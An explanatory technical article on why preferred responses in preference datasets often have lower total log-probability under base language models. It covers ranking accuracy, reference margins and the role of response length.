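# Why human-preferred responses are often less probable than rejected ones under base models

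## Response probability, preference pairs and the reference model

Most chat assistants go through a stage of preference training. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, a rater marks the better one, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, often give the preferred response the lower probability, even though a capable model might be expected to favor good answers already. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, using a range of open models and four public datasets of response pairs. In three of the datasets, the base models gave the preferred response the lower probability more than half the time.

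The result above concerns the probability of the whole response. If one uses the average probability per token instead, the pattern mostly disappears, and in some datasets it reverses.

### From token probabilities to a response's probability

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. To score a finished response, one runs the model on the prompt and response together and multiplies the probabilities it gave to each token in the response. The product is the probability that the model would write exactly this response to the prompt, sampling from these probabilities unaltered.

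Products of this kind get absurdly small, so everyone works with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum:

log p(response | prompt) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + … + log p(last token | everything before it)

This sum is the response's total log-probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with probability 1 contributes 0 nats, and a token with probability 0.37 contributes about −1. The sum excludes the prompt's tokens but usually includes the marker that ends the response. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which applies preference training to software agents, states this convention explicitly and also excludes padding.

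No term in the sum can be positive, so each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives the per-token log-probability, which does not automatically fall as the text gets longer. It is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Li (2026) points out in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* that its negative is the quantity ordinary language-model training minimises. This makes it a reasonable measure of typicality, or how predictable a text is to a base model.

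The two measures can disagree about the same pair. Suppose a rater prefers a longer answer to a shorter one, and a model scores them like this:

| | Tokens | Log-probability per token | Total log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 120 | −0.9 | −108 |
| Rejected response | 60 | −1.0 | −60 |

The preferred response is more probable per token, with a geometric-mean token probability of about 0.41, against 0.37 for the rejected response. But its total log-probability is 48 nats lower, which makes the whole response e^48, or roughly 7 × 10^20, times less probable. To match the rejected response's total at its present length, it would need to average −0.5 nats per token, which would make it far more predictable than either response is now.

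A ratio like e^48 compares the probabilities of two exact strings, so it does not show that the preferred response is a bad one. There are vastly more possible 120-token answers than 60-token answers, and even a model that usually writes long answers has to spread its probability over all of them, which leaves any single long answer with a tiny share. The model in the example would almost never produce either response word for word.

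The numbers in the table are made up, though the totals are realistic. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) reports average log-probabilities of about −0.18 to −0.38 nats per token for responses from several small Qwen2.5 models, scored under two fine-tuned reference models. The mean lengths ran from about 260 to 470 tokens, and multiplying mean length by average score gives totals of roughly −50 to −180 nats. Real pairs can be much more lopsided than the invented one. Chen and colleagues print a case from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset in which a user says they will look up reviews of a VPN service. The preferred reply is about 150 words of advice on choosing a VPN, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." Under a reference model built on Pythia-2.8B, the preferred reply's total log-probability was 457.6 nats lower.

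The right measure depends on the use. Li recommends the per-token score for comparing responses of different lengths. Chen and colleagues report both measures but are wary of the per-token score, because models generate text according to total probability and there is no clear way to sample from the length-normalised version. Their concern is fair if the aim is to predict what a model will generate, but total probability is a poor guide to whether people like text that is hard for a model to predict, because it mixes predictability with length.

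### How people collect preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled preferred and the other rejected by a rater, who may be a person or another model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical set-up in which a worker chats with a model, sees two candidate replies, and marks on a scale which is better. A five-point scale allows ties, while the eight-point scale used in Anthropic's early work does not. Developers usually reduce the rating to a single bit before training, which removes the difference between a slight preference and a strong one.

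Preference pairs can also come from rankings or scores. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, workers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, a dataset used often in this literature. Developers commonly pair the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one.

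A "preferred" response is one judged better than the alternative on the screen, as Lambert stresses, and both may be wrong. Most public datasets either had a single rater per pair or publish only the majority verdict, so one usually can't tell whether raters would all agree on a choice or split evenly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions that raters tend to favour longer responses because they appear more helpful, and to reward confidence even where the answer is wrong. The preference for longer responses matters a good deal here because length lowers a response's total log-probability.

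### From comparisons to a reward

Preference training needs some way to turn these one-bit verdicts into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians also use for rating players from the results of their matches. It supposes that each response has a reward r, a single number for how good it is as an answer to the prompt, and that the chance of a rater choosing response A over response B depends on the difference:

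P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and a response whose reward is three points higher has a 95% chance. Developers fit a reward model so that these probabilities match how often responses are preferred in the dataset. The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number.

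The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score changes nothing. It also assumes that preferences are transitive, so if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A must tend to beat C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences violate both assumptions. *Lecture 8*, from the course material on the website of Lambert's book, adds that people's preferences drift during labelling, vary with the framing, and reduce many separate qualities to one number.

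The Bradley-Terry model doesn't use the language model's own probabilities. Its reward describes which responses raters chose, while log-probability describes what text the language model predicts. A response can therefore have a reward three points higher than its rival's and a total log-probability 48 nats lower. In practice, the two may rise together if people tend to like predictable text, or diverge if they don't. Only data can settle which happens, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes no relationship between them.

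### The reference model and the KL penalty

Developers rarely apply preference training directly to a base model. They first fine-tune it on prompts with good responses, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, follow a common procedure in which they fine-tune a base model such as Llama-3-8B on about 200,000 UltraChat conversations, then run preference training on about 61,000 UltraFeedback examples.

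Developers then make two copies of the fine-tuned model. Preference training changes one copy, while the other, called the reference model, stays frozen. Developers keep the changing copy close to the reference model. Some teams skip the fine-tuning and start from a vendor's chat model, which then serves as the reference model.

Results about base models therefore carry over to reference models only if fine-tuning leaves the ordering within each pair roughly unchanged, which it seems to do. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on the preferred responses, the models ranked the pairs correctly barely more often than before. They did not find this very surprising, because supervised fine-tuning trains a model on good responses without comparing them to worse ones.

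The KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model. It is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. During training, the model samples responses, and the training code compares each response's total log-probability under the current model with its total under the reference. The more probable a response is under the current model than under the reference, the more the code subtracts from the reward. A setting called beta controls the strength of the penalty, and larger values keep the model closer to the reference.

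The penalty exists because reward models make mistakes. A model trained only to maximise the reward will drift towards odd text that happens to score well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already included a penalty to stop the model from moving too far from the reference model, and the InstructGPT team used one to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains directly on the preference pairs without a separate reward model but still compares the trained model with a reference model.

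In their standard forms, both methods use total log-probabilities in the comparison with the reference model, without dividing by length, although dividing may be the better way to test whether raters like predictable text. For the pair in the table, the reference model contributes the full 48-nat gap, and the preferred response's small per-token lead has no separate effect.

### Ranking accuracy and misranked pairs

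Two terms make it possible to count such cases. The reference margin of a pair is the preferred response's total log-probability minus the rejected one's, under the reference model. In the example it is −108 − (−60) = −48. A pair with a negative reference margin is a misranked pair. (Yuan and colleagues call such pairs "pessimistic".)

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in a dataset in which a model gives the preferred response the higher probability. It can be computed from total or per-token probability, and a reported figure means little unless the reader knows which was used. In the table's example, the preferred response has the lower total probability but the higher per-token probability. On a dataset made up entirely of such pairs, the same model would have a total ranking accuracy of 0% and a per-token ranking accuracy of 100%.

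With two responses per prompt, guessing gives a ranking accuracy of 50%. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and Chen and colleagues counted a prompt as correct only if the model put all four in the rater's order, so guessing gives 1 in 24, or about 4%. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset. By a conservative bound that Li calculates, 1,000 independent pairs determine ranking accuracy to within about 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a single result of 47% is hard to distinguish from chance. The same result across many datasets would be stronger evidence that accuracy is below chance.

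Ranking accuracy also ignores the size of the gap. A reference margin of −0.7 means that the preferred response is about half as probable as the rejected one, and a margin of −48 means that it is e^48 times less probable. Each counts as one misranked pair. Averaging the margins would keep that information, but Li warns that a few very improbable texts can dominate the average. High ranking accuracy does not show that a model is good, either. Chen and colleagues use it to study the effects of preference training and do not recommend it as a measure of quality.

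Better reference models misrank fewer pairs, but the improvement is limited. Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model, the fine-tuned model, and one already trained on preferences with a method called SimPO. Even with the SimPO model, about 45% of the pairs had a negative margin. That figure probably overstates how much the model failed to learn from preference training. SimPO trains on length-normalised probabilities, but Yuan and colleagues computed their margins without normalising, so some of those pairs may well be like the one in the table, where the preferred response has a higher probability per token but a lower total probability.

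## How often the preferred response is the less probable one

In public datasets of human preferences, base models give the preferred response a lower total probability than the rejected one in just over half to about three quarters of pairs. Per token, they usually give the preferred response the lower probability in close to half of the same pairs, though the share is sometimes clearly higher or lower.

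Four studies counted how often the preferred response is the less probable one. Chen and colleagues scored seven base models: GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B. Li scored four Qwen2.5 base models on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs used to test reward models. Yuan and colleagues counted misranked pairs in UltraFeedback's training set. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored five newer base models, from Gemma-3-4B to Llama-3.1-70B, on four datasets.

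The ranges in the table run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest, and guessing would give 50% in every row.

| Dataset | Who labelled the pairs | Pairs | Models | Total ranking accuracy | Per-token ranking accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test | Crowdworkers | 1,000 | Seven base models | 45.5–46.5% | 49.9–52.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, training | Crowdworkers | 1,000 | Seven base models | 46.3–46.8% | 52.7–54.4% | Chen and colleagues |
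| SHP, test | Reddit users, by voting | 1,000 | Seven base models | 23.5–24.8% | 40.6–44.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| SHP, training | Reddit users, by voting | 1,000 | Seven base models | 35.1–35.6% | 56.3–58.1% | Chen and colleagues |
| AlpacaFarm, validation | Four people per pair | Under 1,000 (ties removed) | Seven base models | 40.2–42.1% | 49.8–53.6% | Chen and colleagues |
| Synthetic GPT-J | Synthetic, rater not stated | 1,000 | Seven base models | 65.9–78.2% | 81.5–93.6% | Chen and colleagues |
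| UltraFeedback, training | GPT-4 | About 61,000 | Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning and SimPO | About 55% | Not reported | Yuan and colleagues |
| TL;DR, HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback, Skywork | People, people, GPT-4, a mixture | 2,500 each | Five base models | 54–62%, measure not stated | As left | Zhang and colleagues |
| RewardBench | Varies by subset | 5,120 | Four Qwen2.5 base models | Not reported | 61.5–72.6% | Li |

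SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) consists of Reddit comments, and one comment counts as preferred to another if it got more upvotes despite being posted later. AlpacaFarm's validation set is unusual because it includes several people's votes on each pair. The synthetic GPT-J dataset contains model-written answers to instructions on a range of subjects. TL;DR is a set of summaries that people compared for OpenAI, and HelpSteer2 is a set of responses that people rated for NVIDIA.

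### Total probability

Each figure is an estimate from a sample. If a model ranks a share p of n randomly drawn pairs correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 1,000 pairs and a share near one half, this is 1.6 percentage points, so about 95% of samples would fall within 3.1 points of the true value. The bound that gave 4.3 points for the same sample size is wider because it has to hold for any underlying distribution. On RewardBench's 5,120 pairs, Li got a margin of 1.9 points from the bound and about 1.3 from resampling the pairs many times.

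HH-RLHF is the least clear case. The seven models average 46.1% accuracy on the test pairs, which is about four points, or two and a half standard errors, below chance. A separate sample from the training pairs gave 46.5%. Pooling the two samples reduces the standard error to 1.1 points and leaves accuracy more than three standard errors below 50%. The effect on HH-RLHF is therefore probably real but small, with a base model misranking about 54 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 for guessing.

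On SHP, the models rank only 24% of the test pairs correctly, so the comment with more votes has the lower total probability about three times out of four. They rank 35% of the training pairs correctly. Both figures are much further below 50% than sampling error would explain.

Accuracy on AlpacaFarm falls in between, at 40–42%. Its sample is smaller than the others because Chen and colleagues excluded pairs on which the raters tied. The published percentages come in steps of about 0.2 points, which suggests that slightly under 500 pairs remained and that the standard error is closer to 2.3 points. Accuracy is still at least three standard errors below chance. Chen and colleagues also report that total accuracy drops to about 35% when ties are included. A model is then counted as correct on a tied pair only if it gives the two responses nearly equal probability, so the drop doesn't reflect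 accuracy on pairs where people had a preference.

The seven models do not provide seven independent confirmations, because they appear to have scored the same 1,000 pairs from each dataset, and an unlucky draw would affect them all. Their total accuracies are also very similar. The lowest and highest are one percentage point apart on the HH-RLHF test pairs and half a point apart on the SHP training pairs, even though GPT-2 is a much weaker language model than Gemma-7B. If each model had scored its own random sample, chance alone would usually have produced a wider spread. Whatever pushes total accuracy below 50% on these datasets seems to depend mostly on the pairs and hardly at all on how well the model predicts text.

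On the synthetic GPT-J pairs, however, all seven models gave the preferred response the higher total probability in about two thirds to three quarters of cases. The claim that base models generally give good answers low probability is therefore too broad, even when judged by total probability, the measure most favourable to it.

### Per-token probability

When Chen and colleagues divided each response's log-probability by its length, accuracy rose for every base model on every dataset. The rise is a minimum for the share of pairs that total and per-token log-probability order differently. Suppose the preferred response is ahead only per token in a share a of pairs, and only in total in a share b. Per-token accuracy then exceeds total accuracy by a − b, so a must be at least as large as that difference.

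For Llama-2-7B, the difference is 6 points on the HH-RLHF test pairs, 11 on AlpacaFarm, 21 on the SHP test pairs and 23 on the SHP training pairs. So in at least a fifth of the SHP pairs, the comment with more votes is more probable per token but less probable in total, probably because it is longer.

The rise brings HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm to about 50% or slightly above. The models average 51.4% on the HH-RLHF test pairs, which is within sampling error of 50%, and 53.6% on the training pairs, which is slightly outside it. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-2 and the two Pythia models score almost exactly 50%, and the four larger models score about 53%. If raters do favour text that is more probable under a base model, the effect is small in these two datasets. The SHP results are harder to interpret, because the models score clearly above 50% on the training pairs and clearly below it on the test pairs.

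Li found much higher per-token accuracy on RewardBench, rising from 61.5% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to 72.6% for the 7-billion-parameter one. With over 5,000 pairs, all of these results are too far above chance for sampling error to explain.

The figures from Zhang and colleagues are also 4 to 12 points above chance. With 2,500 pairs from each dataset, the standard error is about one point, so even a 4-point difference is unlikely to be luck. They define their rate as how often a base model assigns the preferred response a higher "likelihood", which could mean either measure. Elsewhere in the paper they use per-token log-probability for a regression on HelpSteer ratings, so that is the more likely meaning here too.

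Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, as did Yuan and colleagues, but this overlap doesn't settle the matter. In Yuan and colleagues' count, base Llama-3-8B misranked more pairs than the SimPO-trained model did, so its total accuracy is below 55%. The lowest rate in Zhang and colleagues' range is 54%, for an unspecified combination of model and dataset, so the two results would be compatible under either reading.

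Chen and colleagues count an exact tie in probability as a correct ranking, while Li counts it as incorrect. Li found ties in at most 1% of pairs in one set of runs, so this difference can't explain a gap of 10 or 20 points.

### Why the four-way UltraFeedback scores are not comparable

Chen and colleagues also report accuracies for UltraFeedback and a dataset of Stack Exchange answers. On UltraFeedback, the seven base models score 1.4–1.7% by total probability and 2.1–2.7% per token. On Stack Exchange, six of the seven score 21–23% by total probability and Pythia-1.4B scores 12.7%, while all seven score 28–33% per token.

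These exact-match scores measure the share of prompts on which a model ranks every response in the same order as the raters, not the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Suppose raters rank four answers A, B, C, D, and a model ranks them B, A, C, D. The model orders five of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%. If it made this mistake on every prompt, its exact-match score would be 0%, below the 4% expected from guessing.

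The low UltraFeedback scores could still reflect a real tendency to put worse answers first, but we can't tell from them how common it is. GPT-4's scores can also tie, which leaves no correct order for the tied responses. On Stack Exchange, the score expected by chance depends on the number of answers to a question. A random ordering is entirely correct 50% of the time with two answers, 17% with three and 4% with four, so a score of 22% could be above or below chance depending on the mix.

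The pairwise count by Yuan and colleagues is therefore more useful for UltraFeedback. They used the full training set of about 61,000 pairs, so the standard error is only 0.2 percentage points. But their 45% figure is for the SimPO-trained model, and it is not enough to conclude that the base model or the fine-tuned model misranked more than half of the pairs.

Even the exact-match scores rise for all seven models on both datasets when Chen and colleagues divide by length. Scores on the pairwise datasets also rise.

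### The gap between SHP's training and test pairs

Accuracy on SHP differs between the test and training pairs by more than sampling error can plausibly explain. Averaged over the seven models, total accuracy is 24.0% on the test pairs and 35.4% on the training pairs, and per-token accuracy is 43.4% and 57.4% respectively. The difference between two samples of 1,000 has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so these gaps are five or six standard errors wide. On HH-RLHF, the test and training pairs differ by only less than half a point in total accuracy and about 2 points in per-token accuracy.

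Chen and colleagues don't explain the gap. It seems unlikely that the gap arose because the base models' pretraining data included the comments in the training half. Both halves come from Reddit, and pretraining data that included a thread would probably contain the rejected comment as well as the preferred one. The per-token gap is also between 12 and 16 points for every model, from GPT-2 to Gemma-7B, although their developers trained them on different text.

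A more plausible explanation is that the two samples contain different kinds of pairs. SHP covers many subjects, and a forum where readers reward detailed technical answers may give quite different results from one where they reward short jokes. The 1,000 pairs may also not be independent. If many came from the same few threads or included the same popular comment, the real sampling error would be larger than the formula gives. Breaking the results down by forum and by thread could test both ideas.

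For now, SHP is poor evidence about per-token probability, because its test pairs suggest that Reddit users vote for unpredictable comments and its training pairs suggest the opposite. The result for total probability is more reliable, since accuracy is far below 50% in both sets.

### Model size and prompt format

Larger models usually have higher per-token accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from Li, because the Qwen2.5 models belong to one family and scored identical pairs:

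- 0.5 billion parameters: 61.5%
- 1.5 billion: 66.5%
- 3 billion: 69.3%
- 7 billion: 72.6%

The average per-token margin in favour of the preferred response also rose from 0.09 to 0.20 nats. At 0.20 nats, the preferred response's tokens are about 22% more probable, as a geometric mean, than the rejected response's. Zhang and colleagues likewise found generally higher rates for their larger models, such as Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B.

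In Chen and colleagues' results, the effect of model size depends on the dataset. On the synthetic pairs, per-token accuracy rises from 81.5% for GPT-2 to an average of 93% for the four 7B models, and total accuracy from 66% to about 78%. On the HH-RLHF test pairs, the 7B models' per-token accuracy is only about 2 points higher than GPT-2's, and their total accuracy is no higher. The models also differ in training data, so this comparison isolates the effect of size less well than Li's.

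This gives some reason to doubt that a much larger base model would correct the total ranking on human-labelled datasets. But none of the seven models is large by current standards, and extrapolating from 7 billion parameters to frontier models is risky.

Prompt format could also affect the result, because a base model is trained to continue documents and may assign different probabilities to the same response depending on how the conversation is laid out. Li scored RewardBench with a plain prompt and again with the Qwen chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Accuracy for the four base models changed by 0.0 to 0.6 points, which is small enough to ignore.

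The format had more effect on Qwen's instruction-tuned models. The tuned 3B model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.2%, and its average margin nearly doubled, from 0.27 to 0.50 nats per token. The tuned 7B model's accuracy rose only from 77.1% to 77.8%, but its margin also nearly doubled. When a vendor's chat model is the reference, margins may therefore not be comparable across formats, even where the ranking accuracies are similar. Li's test covers only one family of models and only per-token scores, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect of format on total probability or on older base models such as GPT-2.

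### Human labels and GPT-4 labels

The evidence that preferred responses are usually less probable in total comes from human labels: crowdworkers' choices for HH-RLHF, judgments from four raters per pair for AlpacaFarm, and Reddit votes for SHP. For GPT-4's labels, only the pairwise count by Yuan and colleagues certainly uses total probability. In that count, the preferred response was more probable in about 55% of pairs, but the model had already been trained on preferences.

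The difference between UltraFeedback and SHP doesn't show that GPT-4 favours probable text more than people do, because the datasets differ in too many other ways. UltraFeedback's responses come from a varying set of language models, SHP's come from Reddit users, and the models used to score them also differ. A fair test would need people and GPT-4 to label the same pairs.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to such a comparison, since they ran the same five models on human-labelled, GPT-4-labelled and mixed datasets. They found rates above 50% throughout and concluded that human annotators favour typical text. Their results for TL;DR and HelpSteer2 are directly relevant to that claim. Those for UltraFeedback are not, because GPT-4 chose its preferred responses, and those for Skywork are only partly relevant because its labels are mixed.

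Even among the human labels, "preferred" covers different kinds of judgement. HH-RLHF crowdworkers compared two replies side by side, whereas a Reddit user who upvoted a comment in SHP may never have seen the one it is paired with. SHP requires the preferred comment to be the later one, so it can't have won by being visible for longer, but votes can still depend on who was reading the thread and which comments were already near the top.

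Labelling errors pull accuracy towards 50%. If a model agrees with the correct label on 60% of pairs, and a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random, it agrees with the recorded label on only 55% (0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25). Such errors could hide a moderate preference for predictable text in HH-RLHF, but they can't push accuracy below 50% unless they favour the less probable response. Random mistakes by raters therefore don't explain the results for total probability. If anything, the true figures would be further from 50% than the recorded ones.

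### Disagreements that remain after matching the measure

Chen and colleagues found that base models rank fewer than half of human-labelled pairs correctly, while Li found that they rank up to 73% correctly. These results fall on opposite sides of 50% because Chen and colleagues' low scores are based on each response's total probability, while Li's are based on probability per token. The measure doesn't explain the whole gap, since the seven older models still score only 50–54% per token on HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm, against 61–73% for the Qwen2.5 models on RewardBench.

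Model size can't be the main reason for the remaining difference. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 61.5% on RewardBench, while Gemma-7B, more than ten times larger, scored 52% on the HH-RLHF test pairs. The Qwen models are newer, and their training data may have included more text like chat assistants' answers, which might explain some of the difference.

Differences between datasets probably account for more of the variation. Chen and colleagues' seven models average about 90% accuracy per token on the synthetic pairs and about 51% on the HH-RLHF test pairs, a gap of almost 40 points with the same models. Li also found large differences within RewardBench, with high agreement on the code subsets and lower agreement on those about safety, refusals and deliberately tricky comparisons. Base models are trained on a lot of working code, but they may assign a low probability to a polite refusal, even where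 raters consider it the right answer.

How often a base model favors the preferred response probably also depends on how clearly that response is better. Chen and colleagues looked at individual HH-RLHF pairs that a Pythia-2.8B reference model already ranked correctly by a wide margin. In most of them, the preferred response was unambiguously better. They printed only a few examples, so this is suggestive at best, but it fits with the high scores on the synthetic pairs and the near-chance scores on HH-RLHF, where both responses in a pair came from closely related versions of the same 52-billion-parameter model.

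Cleaner labels alone are evidently not enough to produce scores like those on RewardBench. AlpacaFarm has four raters per pair, and Chen and colleagues removed the ties, so its labels should be cleaner than those in a dataset with one rater per pair. The models still barely beat chance on it when responses are compared by per-token probability.

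## How length changes the comparison

Every extra token makes a response less probable as a whole, and raters tend to choose the longer of two responses. Together, these facts explain most of base models' low accuracy when they rank human-labelled pairs by total probability. The usual correction is to divide each response's log-probability by its length, but this tends to favour long responses.

### Splitting the gap in two

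If one response is k times as long as another, it has the higher total log-probability only if its average negative log-probability per token is less than 1/k of the other's. For a response twice as long, that means less than half. Two fluent answers to the same prompt seldom differ that much in predictability, so the longer one nearly always has the lower total log-probability, unless the lengths are close.

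The gap between two totals splits exactly into a part due to length and a part due to predictability:

gap = (difference in length) × (mean of the two per-token log-probabilities) + (mean length) × (difference in per-token log-probability)

In the running example, the preferred response has 120 tokens at −0.9 nats each, and the rejected one has 60 tokens at −1.0. The 60 extra tokens, at the midpoint of −0.95 nats each, contribute −57 nats to the reference margin. The preferred response's advantage of 0.1 nats per token, multiplied by the mean length of 90 tokens, contributes +9. The reference margin is therefore −48 nats.

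Using the midpoint of the two responses' per-token rates is a convention. Counting the extra tokens at the preferred response's rate gives a length part of 54 nats and a predictability part of 6. Counting them at the rejected response's rate gives 60 and 12. The length part is much larger under any of these choices.

### How much longer preferred responses are

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer of two responses was the preferred one. The rate was 55.7% for WebGPT, in which people compared long answers to questions, and 59.6% for technical answers on Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes. It was 63.1% for RLCD, a synthetic dataset in which a model writes one response when prompted for a good answer and the other when prompted for a bad one.

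If length alone decided the ranking, with the shorter response always having the higher total probability, total ranking accuracy would be about 44% on WebGPT, 40% on Stack Exchange and 37% on RLCD. Chen and colleagues' base models scored about 46% on HH-RLHF and 40–42% on AlpacaFarm, so a modest preference for longer answers is enough to produce accuracies in that range.

The average difference in length between preferred and rejected responses is often small. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found a difference of about four tokens in HH-RLHF and under three in the TL;DR summaries. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that preferred responses in HH-RLHF were 2.87 words longer on average, with most pairs close to zero. Its mean lengths, 956 and 940 characters, are much larger than the first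 paper's figures imply, probably because they include the conversation that both responses share, which doesn't affect the difference.

Two newer datasets contain much longer responses. For *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five candidates for each of 5,000 prompts. It chose the longest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance, which is a mild but real tendency. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a set of Portuguese pairs in which the type of prompt determines whether the preferred response is longer. On harmless prompts, the preferred response comes from a larger model and is longer. On harmful prompts, the preferred response is a safe reply less than half as long as the rejected one, which complies with the request.

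| Dataset | Preferred, mean length | Rejected, mean length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 tokens | Park and colleagues |
| TL;DR | 37.9 tokens | 35.2 tokens | Park and colleagues |
| PIKA | 5,343 characters | 4,969 characters | *PIKA* |
| GigaVerbo-v2, harmless prompts | 536 tokens | 428 tokens | *Tucano 2 Cool* |
| GigaVerbo-v2, harmful prompts | 275 tokens | 730 tokens | *Tucano 2 Cool* |

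When responses are long, a small percentage difference in length can produce a large gap in log-probability. PIKA's preferred responses are only 7.5% longer than its rejected ones, but that is roughly 95 tokens. If each extra token lowers the total log-probability by just 0.3 nats, together they lower it by about 28 nats. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found that the HH-RLHF pairs hardest for DPO to correct, those with the most negative reference margins, were also substantially longer than the easy ones.

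Preferred responses are not longer in every dataset. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports no discernible difference in average length between preferred and rejected responses, whether people or a model did the ranking. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes preferred and rejected responses in the Tülu 3 preference data as similar in length. In that paper's own data, which pairs the outputs of small models, the preferred responses are usually shorter, possibly because the weakest models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit.

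Preferred responses probably tend to be longer than rejected ones in both SHP and AlpacaFarm, and by a good deal in SHP, though neither Singhal and colleagues nor Park and colleagues measured the length gap in these datasets. The inference rests on the rise in accuracy under per-token scores, which was largest in SHP, because a preferred response can score higher per token but lower in total only if it is longer.

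### Whether raters want the length or the content

Longer answers often contain more content, so people who prefer them don't necessarily prefer length itself. *BA-DPO* (2026) makes this point about MultiPref, a human-annotated dataset in which the longer answer is sometimes better.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tried to separate length from other features in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated responses from 21 language models on a 100-point scale. Their regression compares responses to the same prompt and controls for the model that wrote each one, its position on the screen and eleven other features of the text. A response one standard deviation longer than usual for its prompt scored 5.56 points higher, the largest association of any feature. Relevance to the prompt had the next largest, at 3.69 points.

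In later turns, participants compared two samples from the same model, and the association with length fell to 1.84 points but stayed clearly positive. Raters' preference for certain models therefore can't explain all of it. But the regression can't distinguish padded answers from informative ones, because its features measure informativeness only crudely.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested padding directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to be wordier, with roughly the same content, and asked three people to judge each pair. They did the same for four other features, such as jargon and vagueness. Preference models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, human choices correlated mildly negatively with the added feature, averaging −0.12. People probably reward longer answers in ordinary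 datasets mainly for their extra content.

Extra sentences lower a response's total probability whether they are useful or padding. But if they are useful, controlling for length may also remove part of what raters valued.

### Why dividing by length favours longer responses

Dividing a response's total log-probability by its number of tokens usually favors longer responses. Later tokens tend to be more probable than earlier ones because the model has more text to predict them from, so they raise the average.

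Suppose that the start of a response adds a fixed 12 nats of surprisal, because the topic and approach are not yet settled, and that every token adds a further 0.8 nats. A 60-token response then totals 12 + 48 = 60 nats, or 1.0 per token. A 120-token response totals 12 + 96 = 108 nats, or 0.9 per token. These figures match the two responses in the standing example. The preferred response's lead of 0.1 nats per token could therefore come entirely from spreading the same 12 nats over more tokens, with no difference in how predictable the writing is.

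Measurements of language models support the general idea. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that, for a model of fixed size, the average cost of a token falls as a power law with its position in the context. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) gives a rough formula:

cost at position t ≈ long-run cost + (unigram entropy − long-run cost) / t^p

Unigram entropy is the average loss (negative log probability) per token under a model that uses only token frequencies, and p is an exponent below 1. Loss could in principle decline at later positions because documents tend to begin with their hardest parts. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) avoids this problem by using a dataset whose sequences start at random points, so a decline in loss shows that the earlier text helps predict later tokens.

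The formula counts positions from the start of the context, so the size of the bias depends on the prompt's length. For example, if p = 0.5 and the unigram entropy is 5 nats above the long-run surprisal per token, then after a 50-token prompt, a 120-token response would look about 0.07 nats per token more predictable than a 60-token one because of its length alone. After a 500-token prompt, the difference would be less than 0.01 nats per token. Per-token scores should therefore be most misleading for long answers to short prompts.

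These are averages over large amounts of text, and a single response may behave differently. Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* that information density often jumps where a text changes topic, and that a dense professional talk may open with predictable greetings. If a chat reply begins with a stock phrase and then turns technical, its tokens could become less probable on average as it goes on. Repetition has the opposite effect because repeated text is very easy to predict, so a long, bad answer can have a very high average probability per token.

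Per-token averages are also less stable for short responses. One unusual word can greatly change an average over five tokens but barely moves an average over 200. Very short responses will therefore appear at both extremes of a per-token ranking more often than long ones.

### Why no model samples from the per-token score

A model samples a response one token at a time, so the probability of producing that response is the product of its token probabilities. Sampling doesn't adjust this probability for length, which is unknown until the response ends.

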